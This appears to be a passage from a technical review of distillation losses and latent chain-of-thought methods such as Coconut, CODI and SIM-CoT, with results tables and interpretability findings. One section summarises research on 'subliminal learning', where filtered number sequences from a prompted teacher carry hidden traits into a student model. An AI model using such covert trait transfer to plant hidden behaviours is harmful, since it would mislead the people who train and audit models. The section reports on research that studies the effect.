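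An output-based term would correct the ranking if the concept affects the teacher's probabilities on the training inputs. For example, when $x_3$ is 25, the answer is 1 if $s_2$ is even and 26 if it is odd. Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02. Student A can't tell the two cases apart, so it does best by giving each answer 0.5, for a forward KL of 0.60 nats at the answer token. Student B can bring this KL close to zero.

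If $x_3$ is always even, however, the answer doesn't depend on whether $s_2$ is even or odd, so A can minimize the output term without learning it. A shortcut to the same answer could also keep the output loss low. The question of whether a low loss reflects the intermediate steps or a shortcut arises for CODI, whose distillation term compares hidden states just before the answer.

### How closely students match their teachers

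Students often don't match their teachers very closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, meaning how well its predictions match the teacher's. They distilled an image classifier into a student with the same architecture, so the student had the capacity to match it perfectly. Even with many synthetic images added to the distillation data, the two models gave the same label to fewer than 80% of test images. With less distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have copied the teacher exactly.

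A student that agrees more with its teacher hasn't necessarily learned more from it. The best training method reached 86% agreement with a teacher made of five networks. But students trained to imitate a completely different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as much, presumably because accurate models tend to give the same correct answers.

The match was poor partly because training got stuck. In a smaller network, student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and on only 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of random weights and at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. With 25% or less, the student settled on a worse solution. A distillation loss can therefore level off well above the lowest value the student could reach.

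Imitating a stronger language model's text can also transfer its style without much of its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT used a list, the imitation model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also raised the share of the imitation model's outputs with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%.

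Gudibande and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general ChatGPT conversations, and its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of the test raised the score to 22, so imitation worked better when the training data covered the skill being tested. The training loss was cross-entropy averaged over the response tokens, many of which probably reflected style.

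More recent work finds that distillation helps small models, although not necessarily by making them reason like their teachers. Ramesh and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on 19 tasks. On mathematics, distillation improved the performance of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student by 10.4%, but that of a 7-billion-parameter one by only 0.2%. Adding heavy noise to the teacher's logits reduced one small student's accuracy from 55.9% to 5.9%, which shows that the teacher's signal mattered.

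The students that agreed most with their teachers were not the most accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and agreement on final answers was negative on all six mathematics datasets, and statistically significant on two. The correlation between accuracy and similarity to the teacher's written reasoning ranged from −0.25 to 0.01. That similarity score mostly measured overlap in wording, so a student that followed the same steps in different words could score low.

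### Training on the student's own outputs

On-policy distillation makes it possible to compare the fall in loss directly with the gain in accuracy. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, trained students of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters for 200 updates each. These are four of their mathematics runs, where the gap is the initial difference in accuracy between student and teacher:

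| Student | Teacher | Loss at start | Lowest loss | Accuracy gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 0.455 | 0.017 | 12.0 points | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.136 | 0.089 | 2.8 points | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | 0.263 | 0.092 | 22.8 points | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 0.099 | 0.069 | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The teacher JustRL-1.5B is the student model after further reinforcement learning. The loss against this teacher fell by 96%, but the student closed only 71% of the accuracy gap. With larger teachers, much of the loss remained when it stopped falling.

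The two Qwen runs show why losses against different teachers are hard to compare. The same student reached a lower loss with the ordinary 4-billion-parameter teacher than with the one trained further on mathematics, but its accuracy rose by only a tenth as much. Its loss against the ordinary teacher was low from the start, even though that teacher was about 14 points more accurate than the student, so the low loss didn't mean the student had little left to learn.

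Zhao and colleagues found that their estimate of the gradient's strength fell early in the stalled runs, but they don't claim to know why. They also found that the students' hidden states changed very little in every run, including the successful ones, so a large fall in loss didn't require a large change in representation.

A student can become less accurate by moving closer to a better teacher. Li and colleagues first distilled the student, JustRL-1.5B, towards the weaker model it came from, and it lost almost exactly the accuracy it had gained from reinforcement learning. They then used R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, which scored slightly higher than the student, and accuracy fell to about the same level as with the weaker teacher. The larger teacher's advantage evidently didn't show up in the probabilities it gave to tokens in the student's text.

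In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's most probable tokens rose from 72% to 91%. Li and colleagues could make failing runs succeed by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses. This didn't help in the two cases where Zhao and colleagues tried it, so it is unclear how generally the method works.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also transfer traits that are not visible in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). In their main experiment, they prompted a teacher to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers developed the same preference, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. The effect appeared mainly when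 the teacher and the student started from the same model.

Blank and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They measured the average shift that a prompt such as "You love cats" produced in the teacher, then the average shift that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers produced in the student. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they removed the teacher's shift while it was generating the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the behaviour.

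The shift affects both number tokens and statements about animals, so training on the numbers can change the statements too. Adding the shift to a model made it better at predicting numbers it had generated under the same prompt, but not reliably better at predicting another model's numbers. This could explain why the student needs to start from the same model as the teacher. Students also learned randomly chosen shifts that had no recognisable meaning. The loss on the numbers fell for every kind of shift tested, whether or not the student's preferences changed, and it was impossible to tell from the numbers themselves whether they had.

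The effect is fragile in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the LoRA rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. For one Qwen student, the share of responses mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only to 12.9% when testing used none. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models.

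*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a trait related to the one in the teacher's prompt instead of the prompted trait itself. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work had transferred not only preferences but also capabilities, such as predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights.

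## The loss terms that train latent reasoning in Coconut and CODI

The distillation losses described so far compare the student with a target from a teacher. A latent token has no such target, because nobody knows what its 768 entries (in GPT-2 Small) should be for a given question. Ning, Kuo and Gomes (*Learning When to Stop*, 2025) point out that trainers therefore cannot apply cross-entropy to latent tokens. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes direct supervision of latent states as infeasible.

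The training data does contain written reasoning, however. Most experiments use GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems with 1,319 test questions, and GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged training set of about 385,000 examples generated with GPT-4. The reasoning steps in GSM8k-Aug are bare calculations. For example, one problem is to find how many of 600 employees got neither a promotion nor a bonus, if 30% got a promotion and 10% got a bonus. The steps are 600 × 30 / 100 = 180, 600 × 10 / 100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240 and 600 − 240 = 360.

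A trainer could ignore these steps, put latent tokens between the question and the answer, and train on the answer alone. When Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the model answered 14.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer directly without reasoning. Coconut and CODI do much better because they use the written steps during training.

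### Coconut replaces written steps in stages

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", begins as ordinary fine-tuning on questions, written steps and answers. In stage $k$, the training program replaces the first $k$ steps with $ck$ latent tokens, where $c$ is the number of latent tokens per step. The loss is the cross-entropy on the text that remains:

$$L^{(k)} = -\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \ln q(w_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{ck}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

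Here $x$ is the question, the $z$'s are latent tokens, and $w_1, \dots, w_{N_k}$ are the tokens of the remaining steps and the answer. The loss has no terms for predicting the question or the latent tokens.

For GSM8k, Hao and colleagues set $c$ to 2. After three stages the model has six latent tokens, and a further stage removes any written steps that are left. They trained GPT-2 for 6 epochs on the full written steps and 3 epochs in each later stage, then kept it in the last stage until epoch 50. They chose the checkpoint by validation accuracy, not loss. Their comparisons show how much each part of the method contributes:

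| Training method | Accuracy on GSM8k |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% |
| Coconut | 34.1% |
| Same stages, with "pause" tokens instead of latent tokens | 24.1% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% |
| Latent tokens without the stages | 14.4% |

A pause token is an ordinary special token, so it gives the model extra computation but doesn't pass on a hidden state. Gradually removing the reasoning steps helped a little on its own and much more when combined with latent tokens.

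Hao and colleagues stress that this loss encourages a latent token to help predict later text, not to compress the step it replaces. In the example about employees, stage 1 removes the calculation of 180. The next step, 600 × 10 / 100 = 60, doesn't use 180, but the third, 180 + 60 = 240, does. A latent token could carry the 180 forward, but the model could also recalculate it from the question, which is still in its context, when it writes the third step. In the last stage the only target is 360, so no loss term requires the model to produce 180.

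The stages also make the loss curve hard to interpret, because each stage averages over different tokens. Suppose the written steps have 24 tokens, each with a loss of 0.1 nats, and the answer is one token with a loss of 0.02 nats, since the model can copy it from the last step. The mean is about 0.10 nats. If the answer's loss is 1.5 nats once all the steps are removed, the mean rises to 1.5. Much of that increase comes from dropping 24 easy tokens from the average. This is an inference from the formula, but it suggests comparing losses only within a stage, or tracking the loss on the answer alone across stages.

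### CODI's three losses

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces Coconut's training stages with a single stage. The same model processes each example in two modes. In teacher mode, it reads the question, all the written steps except the last, the words "The answer is:" and the answer. In student mode, it reads the question, produces six latent tokens, and then reads the same words and the answer. Each latent token passes through a small two-layer network, which the paper calls a projection, before it becomes the next input.

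The first two losses are both cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{teacher}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

$$L_{\text{student}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln q(a_j \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_6, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The $y$'s are the tokens of the written steps and the answer, and the $a$'s are those of the answer only. The third loss compares the hidden states of the two modes at the colon in "The answer is:", the last token before the answer. With $M$ layers and $d$ coordinates per hidden state, it is

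$$L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \frac{1}{d\,\sigma_l}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\,\text{sg}\!\left[h^{l}_{\text{teacher},i}\right] - h^{l}_{\text{student},i}\right|$$

The total is $\alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$.

The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that the teacher's hidden state is treated as a constant when computing this gradient. Without it, the gradient would also pull the teacher towards the student, and the model could lower the loss by making the teacher's state less informative. The divisor $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the teacher's hidden states at layer $l$ in the current batch. Some layers have much larger hidden states than others and would dominate the average without this division.

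Shen and colleagues chose the colon because the model can use that position to gather information from all the preceding steps. They also argue that written reasoning changes the hidden state there by a simple shift, which the student can learn. In a simplified attention layer, the output is a sum with one term for each earlier token, so adding reasoning steps adds terms and leaves the others unchanged. But the derivation leaves out the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1, so in a real transformer adding tokens also reduces the weight on the existing ones. The argument makes the choice of loss plausible but doesn't prove that matching this state transfers the reasoning.

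For GPT-2, all three weights are 1. For Llama-3.2-1B, Shen and colleagues raise the distillation weight $\gamma$ to 20 because they found Llama's distillation loss was much smaller. A raw distillation loss of 0.05 therefore adds 1.0 to the total for Llama but 0.05 for GPT-2, and readers can't tell from the raw losses which student is closer to its teacher.

The example code in the paper suggests one possible reason for the difference. It computes a smooth L1 loss and divides it by the standard deviation. Smooth L1 is usually half the squared difference for differences below 1 and the absolute difference minus 0.5 for larger ones. Suppose a student is off by half a standard deviation in every coordinate. If the standard deviation is 4, the raw difference is 2 and the loss is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the raw difference is 0.1 and the loss is 0.005 / 0.2, or 0.025.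 Plain L1 would give 0.5 in both cases. With smooth L1, a model whose hidden states vary less would therefore have a lower loss for an equally good match. Shen and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and the code they ran may differ from the example.

### Where the gradients reach

None of these losses has a term at a latent token. The latent tokens change only because later positions depend on them:

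| Loss | Where the model is scored | Does the gradient pass through the latent tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, stage $k$ | Remaining written steps and the answer | Yes, from the later text |
| CODI, teacher | Written steps and the answer, in teacher mode | No |
| CODI, student | The answer, in student mode | Yes, from the answer |
| CODI, distillation | The colon before the answer, at every layer | Yes, from the colon |

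The teacher loss can still affect the latent tokens indirectly, because both modes use the same weights. Shen and colleagues list the distance between the latent tokens and the loss as a limitation. The gradient for the first latent token comes from at least six positions later, which may make training harder, especially with longer chains. The colon can attend to the first latent token directly, which gives the gradient a shorter path, but the signal still starts at the end.

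In the modulo-50 task with inputs 7, 9 and 3, the teacher would read 7 and 14 before "The answer is:" and would have to compute 43. A student that used the multiplied-out formula could also give 43 a probability near 1, which would make its answer loss close to zero. If the teacher's hidden state at the colon encodes 14 in some layer, the student has to encode 14 there too to bring the distillation loss to zero, but it could compute the 14 at the colon. No loss term requires any of the six latent tokens to encode 14, or the first latent token to carry out the first step.

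### Reading the three curves

Shen and colleagues report accuracies but not how the three losses changed during training, so what follows is inferred from the formulas.

The teacher loss is the same as in ordinary chain-of-thought fine-tuning, so it can fall just as far while the latent mode remains nearly useless. The student loss covers only the answer, so easily predicted words in the reasoning don't dilute it. If it falls on held-out questions, the model has become better at answering in latent mode, though the loss doesn't show how it reaches those answers.

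The distillation loss is the hardest to interpret because its target changes during training. The stop-gradient keeps this loss from sending gradients through the teacher's hidden states, but the teacher and student share weights, so each update changes those states anyway. According to Shen and colleagues, the two modes start from the same point, diverge, and then gradually converge. If so, the distillation loss could rise early in a successful run. Later, it could fall because the student has moved towards the teacher, or because the teacher's hidden states have become easier to match. It can even fall while the raw difference between them stays the same, because the loss divides that difference by the standard deviation. If the raw difference is 1 and the standard deviation rises from 2 to 4, the normalised difference drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

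Much of the teacher's hidden state at the colon is probably also the same for every question, since the colon and the words just before it never change. A student could match that common part and still miss what is specific to the question. A useful baseline would be the distance between the student's state for one question and the teacher's state for another. If the student's state is hardly closer to the teacher's state for the same question, a low loss is little evidence of reasoning. Using teacher states saved from a single checkpoint would keep the target from changing during training.

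The sum of the three losses is less informative than any one of them. If the teacher loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the student loss stays at 1.2 and the weighted distillation loss at 0.3, the total drops by 20%, even though neither of the losses for latent mode has improved.

### What happens when parts of CODI are missing

Shen and colleagues trained several altered versions of CODI with GPT-2 and tested them on GSM8k:

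| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CODI | 43.7% |
| Separate teacher trained alongside, student also learns written reasoning | 42.7% |
| No projection of latent tokens | 42.5% |
| Separate fixed teacher, student also learns written reasoning | 42.2% |
| Final written step kept | 31.7% |
| Separate fixed teacher | 27.1% |
| No L1 term | 24.5% |
| No chain of thought | 19.1% |

CODI is 24.6 points better than training without any chain of thought, and removing the L1 term loses 19.2 of those points. The model trained without this term still wrote good reasoning in teacher mode, so its teacher loss would presumably have been low, but it benefited little from that ability in latent mode. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the distillation loss is important, although it doesn't show what the latent tokens encode.

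With a separate fixed teacher, accuracy fell to 27.1%, but it returned to 42.2% when the student also learned to write out its reasoning. Learning both modes seems to matter far more than sharing a model with the teacher. Shen and colleagues take the remaining differences as evidence that a shared, moving teacher helps, but 1.5 points is only about 20 test questions, and the CODI results come from single runs. Someone who wanted an interpretable distillation curve could probably use a fixed teacher and lose little accuracy.

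Keeping the final written step lowered accuracy by 12 points, even though it gave the teacher more information. In the example about employees, that step ends in the answer, 360. The teacher can copy 360 from the text just before the colon, so its hidden state at the colon need not contain anything about 180, 60 or 240. A student can match the answer-specific part of that hidden state by any method that produces 360, including memorisation, and the distillation loss then adds little to the loss on the answer. Without the final step, the teacher has to do the last calculation itself, so its hidden states are more likely to reflect the numbers it uses. The drop in accuracy supports this explanation, but Shen and colleagues don't report measuring what the teacher's hidden states contain in either case.

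Answers that begin with a minus sign cause a similar problem. The token after the colon is the sign, not the number, so information about the number may appear one position later, where no distillation term applies. Removing these examples improved performance. Ning and colleagues also removed them when they retrained CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. They describe the method as fragile. Training often diverged partway through and didn't recover, so they restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They give no figures for this and say differences between their code and the original could be the cause.

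To avoid relying on one token, Ning and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the written reasoning tokens, did the same for the latent tokens, and trained the model to make the two averages match. This gave 42.6% accuracy, lower than CODI's. Matching only the middle 10 of the model's 16 layers also reduced accuracy. The averaged loss sends a gradient directly to every latent token, but it doesn't require the tokens to differ, so six identical latent tokens could match the teacher's average perfectly.

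### Training accuracy and test accuracy

CODI fits its training set less closely than ordinary chain-of-thought fine-tuning does:

| Model | Method | Training accuracy | GSM8k test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Chain-of-thought fine-tuning | 99.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 81.5% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chain-of-thought fine-tuning | 98.9% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 95.0% | 55.6% |

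With GPT-2, the two methods differ by 17.6 points on the training set but by only 0.4 on the test set. Comparing them by how well they fit the training data would greatly overstate the difference in their test performance.

Shen and colleagues suggest that CODI overfits less because its latent tokens have no exact targets. They use this to explain why CODI did slightly better than chain-of-thought fine-tuning on three other sets of arithmetic problems with GPT-2. The explanation fits the Llama results less well, since CODI did worse there on all three sets and had a slightly larger gap between training and test accuracy.

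The training accuracy also puts a lower limit on CODI's answer loss. When a model that always outputs its most probable token gets an answer wrong, the correct token had a probability of at most 0.5 at some position in the answer, so the loss there was at least 0.69 nats. GPT-2 got 18.5% of the training answers wrong, so its loss summed over each answer must average at least 0.13 nats. If its loss curve had levelled off by then, many training examples were still unsolved when it did.

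### Losses for individual latent tokens

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a loss that assigns a written step to each latent token. During training, a second language model of the same design, the decoder, receives latent token $z_k$ and has to write step $k$. If $y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,L_k}$ are the tokens of that step, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{L_k} \ln p_{\text{decoder}}(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,t-1})$$

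The decoder doesn't see the question, so any information specific to the question has to come from the latent token or from the part of the step already written. The gradient passes through the decoder into $z_k$ and on into the main model. After training, the decoder is no longer needed. Wei and colleagues added this loss to both methods and measured accuracy on GSM8k:

| Model | Method | Without step loss | With step loss |
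|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% |

The larger gains for Coconut make sense, because in its final stage only the answer provides supervision, while CODI also has the distillation loss.

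A low step loss gives more information about a particular latent token than any loss in Coconut or CODI, because it shows that the decoder can write step $k$ from $z_k$. But a decoder as large as the main model can also calculate. In the modulo-50 task, if $z_1$ contained only 7 and 9, the decoder could work out 14 on its own, and the step loss would be low even though $z_1$ didn't represent 14 directly. A low step loss also doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce its answer. Wei and colleagues found that decoders larger than the main model slightly reduced accuracy. This could be because a strong decoder leaves less for the latent tokens to do, though there may be other reasons.

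Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, remove the separate decoder. Their method, SELR, trains one model both to answer from its latent tokens and to translate them back into written steps without seeing the question. The translation loss has two forms. In the first, the model produces the matching step from a single latent token, as in SIM-CoT. In the second, it produces the whole chain from all the latent tokens, so it can store any step in any of them. For text-only models, training starts with the first form and ends with the second, so the final stage has no term that ties each latent token to one step. The model may still keep the arrangement it learned earlier.

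### Latent tokens that become nearly identical

Wei and colleagues designed the step loss after seeing Coconut fail when they gave it more latent tokens. On GPT-2, accuracy generally rose as they increased the number from one to four, then fell to 12.5% at five. In the failed model, the latent tokens had become almost identical and had moved away from the model's word embeddings. Decoding them with the logit lens gave mostly numbers and hardly any of the operators, such as plus and minus, that a calculation needs.

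The step loss directly penalises identical latent tokens, which Coconut's loss does not. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the same, the decoder gives the same probabilities for both, so it cannot give a high probability to one step from the first and a different step from the second. At best it gives each step a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats per step. Training with the step loss remained stable up to the largest number of latent tokens that Wei and colleagues tried. This supports their view that the collapse comes from too little supervision of individual steps, although a different learning rate or schedule might also have prevented it.

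However, similarity between latent tokens does not always indicate failure. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, measured the distance between successive latent tokens in published GPT-2 checkpoints. The distance stayed roughly level in ordinary CODI but shrank steadily from one token to the next in CODI with the step loss, even though that version was slightly more accurate in Wei and colleagues' tests. Latent tokens can move closer together as the model settles on an answer, so a small distance needs checking against accuracy and what the tokens encode.

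### Giving latent tokens a target

Another way to handle the missing labels is to redefine the latent token. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) introduces a method called C-MTP, which divides the written reasoning into short spans of, say, two tokens. Each latent token is the average of the embeddings in one span, and a cross-entropy loss trains the model to predict the tokens in the next span. Every latent token therefore has a known target, and training can process all the positions at once instead of producing the latent tokens one by one. However, C-MTP compresses the reasoning less, because the number of latent tokens grows with the length of the text.

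They call this direct supervision, as opposed to the indirect supervision of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, and they compared the two with Llama-3.2-1B. These are their accuracies on GSM8k after training on bare calculations and on steps written as sentences:

| Method | Trained on calculations | Trained on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 61.9% | 53.7% |
| CODI | 53.0% | 47.8% |
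| SIM-CoT | 54.0% | 44.4% |
| C-MTP, two tokens per latent token | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| C-MTP, four tokens per latent token | 40.7% | 25.6% |

SIM-CoT's advantage over CODI was much smaller here than in Wei and colleagues' tests, and it disappeared with sentences. The benefit of supervising each step may therefore depend on the data and training set-up.

Yerram and colleagues also gave C-MTP a distillation loss like CODI's. With two tokens per latent token, removing it lowered accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.1%, whereas removing the same kind of loss from CODI lowered accuracy by 19 points. The two experiments used different base models, but this difference would be expected if distillation mainly makes up for the lack of targets at the latent tokens.

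They also found that more than half of the GSM8k-Aug training examples share just 100 problem structures, with different numbers and wording. A random held-out split would contain the same structures, so a model could get low loss and high accuracy on it by learning only those structures. When they held out whole structures, CODI's accuracy on the unseen ones was 27.1% for three-step problems and 13.8% for four-step problems. C-MTP did better, at 42.9% and 24.0%.

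Both kinds of supervision did badly on longer reasoning. Yerram and colleagues had models write solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, and trained on the correct ones, which averaged about 350 tokens. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, written chain of thought reached about 53% accuracy, while CODI and C-MTP reached about 12–15%, even though the researchers also tried CODI with 10 and 20 latent tokens. C-MTP's output showed that the model usually chose the right words but made arithmetic mistakes or dropped signs, and then continued from its own errors. CODI's latent tokens provided no comparable record of where its reasoning had failed.

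## What latent reasoning models are found to have learned

No loss term in Coconut or CODI specifies what a latent token should contain, so researchers have to study trained models to find out what the tokens do. They have cut latent reasoning short, tried to read numbers from it and swapped latent tokens between problems. The results depend heavily on the task. Latent tokens often contain intermediate results in arithmetic, but fine-tuned models hardly use them on some of the logic puzzles where latent reasoning seemed to work best.

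### Logic puzzles that need no latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied both methods to GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. Every model had six latent tokens. They used GSM8k-Aug and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In one ProsQA puzzle, the model has to pick three useful statements out of several dozen: Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus. The answer is that Tom is a zhorpus.

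Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to test whether a model can search through such links. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, GPT-2 scored 98.0% when trained with Coconut, 76.0% when trained to answer directly, and 74.2% when trained to write out its reasoning. The latent tokens are one possible explanation for the 22-point gain over answering directly.

To test this, they ended the latent reasoning after anywhere from zero to five tokens and made the model answer. They recorded how many latent tokens it needed before its answer stopped changing. In a second test, they replaced each latent token with the average token at that position over many validation problems, which removes anything specific to the problem. These are the results for ProsQA and GSM8k:

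| Model | Latent tokens needed, ProsQA | Latent tokens needed, GSM8k | Accuracy change with averaged tokens, ProsQA | Accuracy change with averaged tokens, GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.0 points | −26.0 points |
| GPT-2, CODI | 4.0% | 53.6% | +0.2 | −31.5 |
| Llama, Coconut | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0 | −5.8 |
| Llama, CODI | 0.7% | 37.7% | 0.0 | −25.0 |

The GPT-2 Coconut model that scored 98.0% gave the same answers on ProsQA with no latent tokens. The result on PrOntoQA was almost the same. By contrast, models that wrote out their reasoning needed 75% to 98% of their steps on ProsQA before their answers stopped changing.

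### What the training contributed

If the latent tokens don't explain the 22 points, something in the training must. Besides lacking latent tokens, the direct-answer model never saw the written reasoning steps that Coconut was trained on, and with GPT-2 it trained for 25 epochs instead of 50.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models that could answer in three modes: directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. All three modes share the same weights and have learned from the same data, so comparing the direct and latent modes shows what the latent tokens add when the model answers. On ProsQA, accuracy was as follows:

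| Model | Direct, trained separately | Latent, trained separately | Direct, joint model | Latent, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 76.0% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 76.0% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama, Coconut | 87.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama, CODI | 87.8% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

Coconut's training raised GPT-2's accuracy when answering directly from 76.0% to 94.2%, and latent tokens didn't raise it further. The improvement could come from the written steps, the extra epochs or both, since the experiment doesn't separate them.

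The separately trained Coconut model didn't need its latent tokens either, even though the last stage of its training always included all six. Joint training could have taught the jointly trained model to ignore its latent tokens, because it also had to answer without them, but that wouldn't explain the separately trained model's result.

Coconut had still learned to solve new puzzles, but it seems to solve them while reading the prompt, before latent reasoning begins. Hao and colleagues had suggested that Coconut's latent tokens explore several paths through the links at once, partly because the first latent token gives some probability to more than one category. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the most probable category at that token is usually already the model's final answer. They also cite concurrent work in which models trained from scratch on ProsQA searched several paths in parallel,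 while fine-tuned models did not. A pretrained model may already be able to solve the puzzle another way and so not need the latent tokens.

### Intermediate results in arithmetic

The latent tokens do matter on GSM8k. Averaging them lowered the scores of three of the four models by at least 25 points. Llama with Coconut lost only 5.8 points, but it had gained little from latent reasoning, scoring 35.7% compared with 30.1% for direct answers.

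A model can depend on its latent tokens without being more accurate than one trained to answer directly. In the joint models, latent reasoning changed GSM8k accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with direct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the three-mode design from an earlier investigation of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. That investigation found a gain of about 4.9 points, while they found a loss of 2.4 with the same method and model. Both figures are far below the 26-point gap between Dilgren and Wiegreffe's separately trained CODI and direct-answer models. However, joint training also reduced the accuracy of latent reasoning. Llama with CODI scored 56.0% when trained for latent reasoning without the direct mode, but only 33.7% in the joint model. The joint models therefore show that much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning on arithmetic could come from training, but they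 don't give a good estimate of how much.

Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to CODI's latent tokens on problems the model had answered correctly, and looked for the intermediate results among the five most probable tokens. They found matches in 97.1% of cases for one-step problems, 83.9% for two-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In GPT-2 with Coconut, the logit lens gave 30, 40 and 70 as the most probable tokens at three successive points in the latent reasoning. A search program checked 1,194 test problems for this kind of pattern. It worked backwards from the answer through the ten most probable tokens at each position, and it required the inputs to a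 calculation to appear before the result.

When the models answered correctly, the program found at least one valid solution in 93% of cases for GPT-2 with Coconut and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. These figures count numbers in the question as available inputs. If the program has to find those numbers in the latent tokens too, the rate falls to 65% for GPT-2 with Coconut and to between 8% and 17% for the others. Those three models mostly stored results and, reasonably, left the original numbers in the question, where later positions can still read them. For these models, the search therefore mainly detected intermediate results rather than complete calculations.

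As a check, the program also searched for solutions taken from other problems. Even the best of five such solutions was found only 2% to 8% of the time, which rules out the possibility that ten tokens per position are enough to find almost anything. The check is fairly easy to pass, though, because the program also requires the answer to appear, and a solution to another problem usually ends in a different answer.

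When the model was wrong, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. Longer solutions were harder to find. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five, and with CODI it fell from 85% to 20%. The search caused some of these misses. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46, but the model apparently added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared.

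### Changing the numbers in the question

Decoding a number such as 17 from a latent token doesn't show that the model calculated it in the expected way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe proposed possible calculations for each decoded number, then changed one of the numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded number changed to the calculation's new result. They made three such changes for each calculation.

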